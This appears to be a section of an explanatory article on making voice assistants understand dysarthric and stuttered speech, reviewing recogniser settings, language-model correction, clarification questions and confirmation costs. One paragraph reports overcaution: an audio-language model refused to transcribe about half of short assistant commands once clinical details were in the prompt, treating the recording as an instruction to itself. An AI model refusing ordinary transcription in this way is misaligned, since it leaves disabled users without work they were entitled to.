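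Some devices listen for as long as the user holds down a button, which avoids the problem because the button replaces the endpointer. It also replaces the wake word, which 25 of the 61 people in the survey said worked for them only sometimes, rarely or never. Twenty-seven had a device with such a button. All of them found it useful, 14 found it extremely useful, and some said they felt less rushed. But a button is little help to anyone who cannot reach or press it.

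Recorded shortcuts can help when a user has difficulty with the words of a command. Apple's Vocal Shortcuts lets a user choose an action, type in a phrase and say it three times to teach the device, as AbilityNet's *How to perform actions on your device using vocal shortcuts* explains. A phrase can also start a sequence of actions set up in the Shortcuts app. The feature works on iPhones and iPads, and Apple also describes it for the Vision Pro headset. All the processing takes place on the device, according to 9to5Mac, so the recordings need not go to a company's server.

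The user can pick a phrase that is easy to say and sounds unlike their other phrases. This could have helped the woman with Down syndrome whose Echo required a word she did not normally use. Fixed phrases work much better for commands that stay the same, such as "turn off the bedroom light", than for requests that change each time, such as a message or a timer. If a user's voice varies a lot between morning and evening, three recordings made in one sitting may not cover the range.

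Siri also has a switch labelled "Listen for Atypical Speech". The National Aphasia Association's *ATYPICAL SPEECH* (2025) suggests it for people whose speech condition makes it hard for Siri to understand them, and AbilityNet's *How to enable Siri to listen for atypical speech patterns* shows where to find it on iPhones and iPads. There seem to be no published measurements of how much it helps. A user can roughly gauge the effect by saying the same dozen commands with the switch on and then off.

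### During recognition: search settings and the diagnosis

Developers can change how a recogniser chooses between candidate transcripts without retraining its neural networks. The scoring formula in the first section had a weight, γ, for how common a phrase is. Many recognisers also subtract a penalty, δ, for every word in the candidate:

score(C) = log P(C | X) + γ log P_LM(C) − δ · (number of words in C)

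Raising γ makes the recogniser favour familiar commands, and raising δ makes it less likely to turn a repeated syllable into an extra word, the most common error on stuttered speech in the Apple study. Lea and colleagues changed settings of this kind, again choosing the values using the first 50 speakers. For the other 41, the average WER fell from 25.4 to 12.4 per cent. Deleting repeated words and stray "oh"s from the finished transcript lowered it further, to 9.9 per cent. The share of commands for which the assistant would have chosen the wrong action fell from 10.4 to 5.4 per cent.

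Those results come from a 2022 recogniser of an older design, and a current one might gain less. They still compare well with general progress at the time. When Lea and colleagues ran all 91 speakers' recordings through archived Apple recognisers, the WER was only a third lower with the 2022 recogniser than with the 2017 one.

Newer models accept written instructions with the audio, so a user or carer could in principle tell the model about the speaker's condition. Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, tested this on 11,218 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. They gave ten models a plain request for a transcript, a request that included the diagnosis, or one that added clinicians' ratings of features such as imprecise consonants and breathiness.

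None of the ten models made real use of the information. For four, the WER changed by less than one percentage point. Five did worse, and the WER of one of these rose by about 20 points because its written reasoning grew longer with the prompt and displaced the transcript. The tenth model's WER fell from 49.5 to about 16 per cent, but only because it had been describing the recordings instead of transcribing them when it had no clear instruction.

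Some of the failures would be especially awkward in a voice assistant. With clinical details in the prompt, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24 per cent of recordings, up from 2.4 per cent. It refused 52 per cent of the short assistant commands, with replies such as "I cannot fulfill this request", because it treated the recording as an instruction to itself. Other models repeated words in loops that resembled the disfluencies in the speaker's profile.

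Moure and colleagues tested whether the clinical content caused the harm by giving two of the models a different speaker's profile, unrelated text of the same length, or extra transcription instructions. The wrong profile did about as much harm as the right one, the unrelated text did nearly as much, and the extra instructions did the least. This is consistent with Alsayegh and Masood's test, in which short transcription instructions helped GPT-4o. A user who can edit the prompt should limit it to transcription instructions.

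Moure and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, although fine-tuning is outside the scope of this section. Training Voxtral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, on audio alone cut its WER from 13.9 to 6.7 per cent. A version trained with clinical profiles reached 6.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it did equally well when given another speaker's profile. Training therefore stopped the profiles from harming accuracy but did not teach the model to use their contents. None of the test speakers were in the training data, but sentences familiar from training may account for some of the improvement.

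By one calculation, giving the model a profile only for the hardest recordings would lower the word error rate from 6.65 to 5.99 per cent. But the calculation uses the correct transcripts to decide which recordings are hard, and an assistant doesn't have those. Some of the gain could also be chance, because replacing one model's worst results with a second model's output tends to remove some unlucky errors.

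### After recognition: correction by a language model

A recogniser's second or third choice is sometimes better than its first. La Quatra, Koudounas and colleagues (2025) used this in their entry to the first Speech Accessibility Project challenge, described in *Exploring Generative Error Correction for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*. Whisper produced 20 candidate transcripts for each recording, and a selection step kept the top one and four others that differed as much as possible from it and from one another. A language model they had trained on such lists and the correct transcripts then wrote the final version.

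In one case, Whisper's first candidate was "My favorite play is the one that's set on Monday". The second candidate had "pet", "sits" and "my lap" in the right places, and the language model chose it. The table gives the WER in per cent with and without correction.

| Recogniser | Correction | Development speakers | First hidden test | Second hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3, off the shelf | None | 11.6 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
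| Whisper large-v3, off the shelf | 11-billion-parameter model | 7.3 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| Whisper large-v2, fine-tuned | None | 7.2 | 10.9 | 13.0 |
| Whisper large-v2, fine-tuned | 3-billion-parameter model | 6.4 | 10.7 | 12.9 |

With the off-the-shelf recogniser, correction removed more than four points on the development speakers but less than one on either hidden test. La Quatra and colleagues attribute this gap to differences in how people speak. Another likely cause is that the hidden tests excluded sentences that appeared in the training data.

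On the development speakers' assistant commands, correction lowered the fine-tuned recogniser's WER from 6.5 to 5.6 per cent. On single words, the WER stayed at 63 per cent. "Football" came out as "What law?" and "tape" as "Hey". Only 130 recordings were of single words, but they suggest this method would do little for a user who just says "stop".

*Re-Sonance* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeats what a person with dysarthria has said in a clear synthetic voice. Unmodified Whisper transcribes the speech, the Qwen language model corrects the text, and a synthesiser reads it out. The WER comes from Mandarin recordings of 30 people, and 20 listeners judged recordings from ten speakers. The last two columns show how often the output matched the speaker's meaning.

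| Dysarthria | WER before correction | WER after | Meaning matched before | Meaning matched after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 21.6% | 13.7% | 78.8% | 98.3% |
| Moderate | 23.7% | 17.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| Severe | 83.8% | 84.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

A language model can fill a gap when the words around it are right. In the severe group, most of the words were wrong, so the model had almost no correct context to use. The synthetic voice still sounded natural, with an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, but its words seldom matched what the person meant.

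A fluent sentence that the user never said is more dangerous than an obviously garbled one. Suppose someone says "Tell Anna I can't come on Monday" and the recogniser outputs "tell Anna I can come Monday lay". The stray "lay" shows that something has gone wrong. A corrector might tidy this into "Tell Anna I can come on Monday", and the assistant would send the opposite message. In Re-Sonance's severe group, listeners rated the output as almost completely unintelligible, so they would probably have noticed the failure. The risk may be greater at moderate severity, where most corrections are right and people learn to trust them.

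A corrector can lower the average word error rate (WER) by fixing ten harmless errors while introducing one that reverses the meaning. The assistant can keep the original transcript and compare it with the corrected one. If they differ in a name, a number or a word such as "not", it can ask the user before acting. For dictation, it could mark the changed words so the user knows which ones to check.

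### In dialogue: repeated phrases and clarification questions

When an assistant gets a request wrong, people often repeat only the part it misheard. *User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems* (Nguyen, Renkens and colleagues, Apple, 2021) describes a model that merges the repeated part into the original request. If the recogniser turns "Call Uncle LeVar" into "Call Uncle of R" and the user says "No, I said Uncle LeVar", the model replaces "of R" with "LeVar" and keeps "Call". It represents each word by how it sounds, which helps it find the words to replace. It can output only words from the two transcripts.

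One version of the model reduced the WER by 19 per cent in relative terms on requests that users had tried to correct, and another reduced it by 26 per cent. The first also wrongly rewrote 2.2 per cent of the requests that needed no correction, and the second 6.8 per cent. Only 450 of the 9,290 pairs of requests in the test were corrections, so the first version would have made about 190 unnecessary rewrites and the second about 600, which is more than the number of real corrections.

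The method fails if the recogniser makes the same mistake twice, which is likely with dysarthria. Nguyen, Renkens and colleagues suggest that the right word may still be among the recogniser's lower-ranked candidates for one of the two attempts.

An assistant can also ask about words it may have misheard before it acts. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, trained small detectors that use a recogniser's internal signals to flag words it has probably got wrong or missed. The detectors also estimate the cause, and a language model writes a question to suit it. The model asks the user to repeat the words or move somewhere quieter if noise seems to be the problem, and may ask for the spelling if a word seems unfamiliar.

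The word error rate on recorded financial calls with added noise fell from 17.6 to 12.1 per cent after up to three rounds of questions. A language model that was given only the recogniser's candidate transcripts and could not ask questions reduced it only to 17.1 per cent. On clean read speech, asking was no better than guessing. Questions are therefore most useful when none of the candidates contains the right words, as will often be the case with severe dysarthria.

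But the recogniser also has to transcribe the reply correctly. In these tests, a language model played the user and a synthesiser spoke its answers in a clear voice. For speakers with Indian accents, that lowered the WER from 6.1 to 4.7 per cent. When the synthesiser imitated the original speaker's accent, the WER fell only to 5.2 per cent, so about a third of the benefit disappeared. The loss could be much larger for a person with slurred speech. Even spelling a word out can fail, as when one simulated user spelled "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system still chose "Zoe".

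The system never asked about errors that the detectors missed, so those errors passed through unchanged. The detectors caught 58 per cent of the wrong words in clean financial calls but only 39 per cent in accented speech. Peng and colleagues did not test disordered speech, which differs even more from their training material.

The system in *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) is designed to keep its questions short. It interrupts as soon as it identifies a doubtful stretch and asks the speaker to repeat only the words between two clearly heard ones. To decide when to interrupt, it compares the number of errors a repeat would probably fix with a penalty for each interruption and each repeated word. The researchers trained it on pairs of distant and close-up recordings, so it learns to ignore errors that a cleaner recording would not fix, such as confusing two words that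 sound identical.

In recorded meetings, the system removed 23 per cent of the errors when a synthesiser supplied the repeats and 16 per cent when they came from the speakers' own close-up microphones. A language model working without questions removed 6 per cent. The larger gains required up to about six interruptions a minute, which would be exhausting for someone with weak breath support and could disrupt the speech of someone who stutters. Parashar and colleagues warn that people whose speech is under-represented in training data may face more interruptions, though they did not measure this.

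Both systems mostly ask people to repeat the difficult words. Offering a choice, such as "The bedroom or the kitchen?", may work better for a disordered voice, because the recogniser then has to distinguish only two answers.

### When confirmation is worth its cost

An assistant that confirmed every request would be tiring to use. Whether to ask depends on the probability that it has misheard (p), the harm from acting on the mistake (L) and the cost of asking (c). If the user's answer is always understood, asking is worthwhile when:

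p · L > c

The answer may also go wrong. If e is the chance of mishearing it, and R is the cost to the user of starting again after the assistant has wrongly rejected a correct request, then:

expected cost of asking = c + p · e · L + (1 − p) · e · R

The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works. They measure every delay or mistake in seconds of the user's time. A question takes 4 seconds, starting again takes 10, and a wrong song wastes 10. Unlocking the front door by mistake counts as an hour, or 3,600 seconds, to represent the risk of a burglary or of a confused person wandering out.

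| | Play a song | Unlock the front door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the assistant has misheard | 20% | 1% |
| Expected cost of acting at once | 2 s | 36 s |
| Expected cost of asking, if it understands every answer | 4 s | 4 s |
| Expected cost of asking, if it mishears one answer in ten | 5 s | 8.6 s |

The assistant should play the song and let the user object, but it should ask before unlocking the door, even though it is far more likely to have heard that request correctly. If the user's answers are reliable, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 40 per cent for the song, or about one in 900 for the door. The assistant could lock the door without asking, because locking it usually does less harm than unlocking it.

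With severe dysarthria, the assistant may mishear the user's answers as well as their requests. If it mishears 60 per cent of someone's song requests, acting at once delays them by 6 seconds on average, and asking first delays them by 4 if it hears the answers reliably. But if it also mishears three answers in ten, asking causes a 7-second delay and is no longer worthwhile. A user who finds speaking tiring would also consider a question a greater burden than a 4-second delay. For people who can use one, a tap on a phone or an adapted switch gives a more reliable answer than a spoken "yes". The assistant should never treat silence as permission to unlock a door.

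In practice, the chance that an assistant has misheard is unknown, and the recogniser's confidence score is a poor substitute. In tests by Peng and colleagues, a standard confidence measure flagged only 24 per cent of the wrong words in clean financial calls and 13 per cent in accented speech. For a door lock, asking the user to confirm every time is safer than asking only when the confidence score is low.
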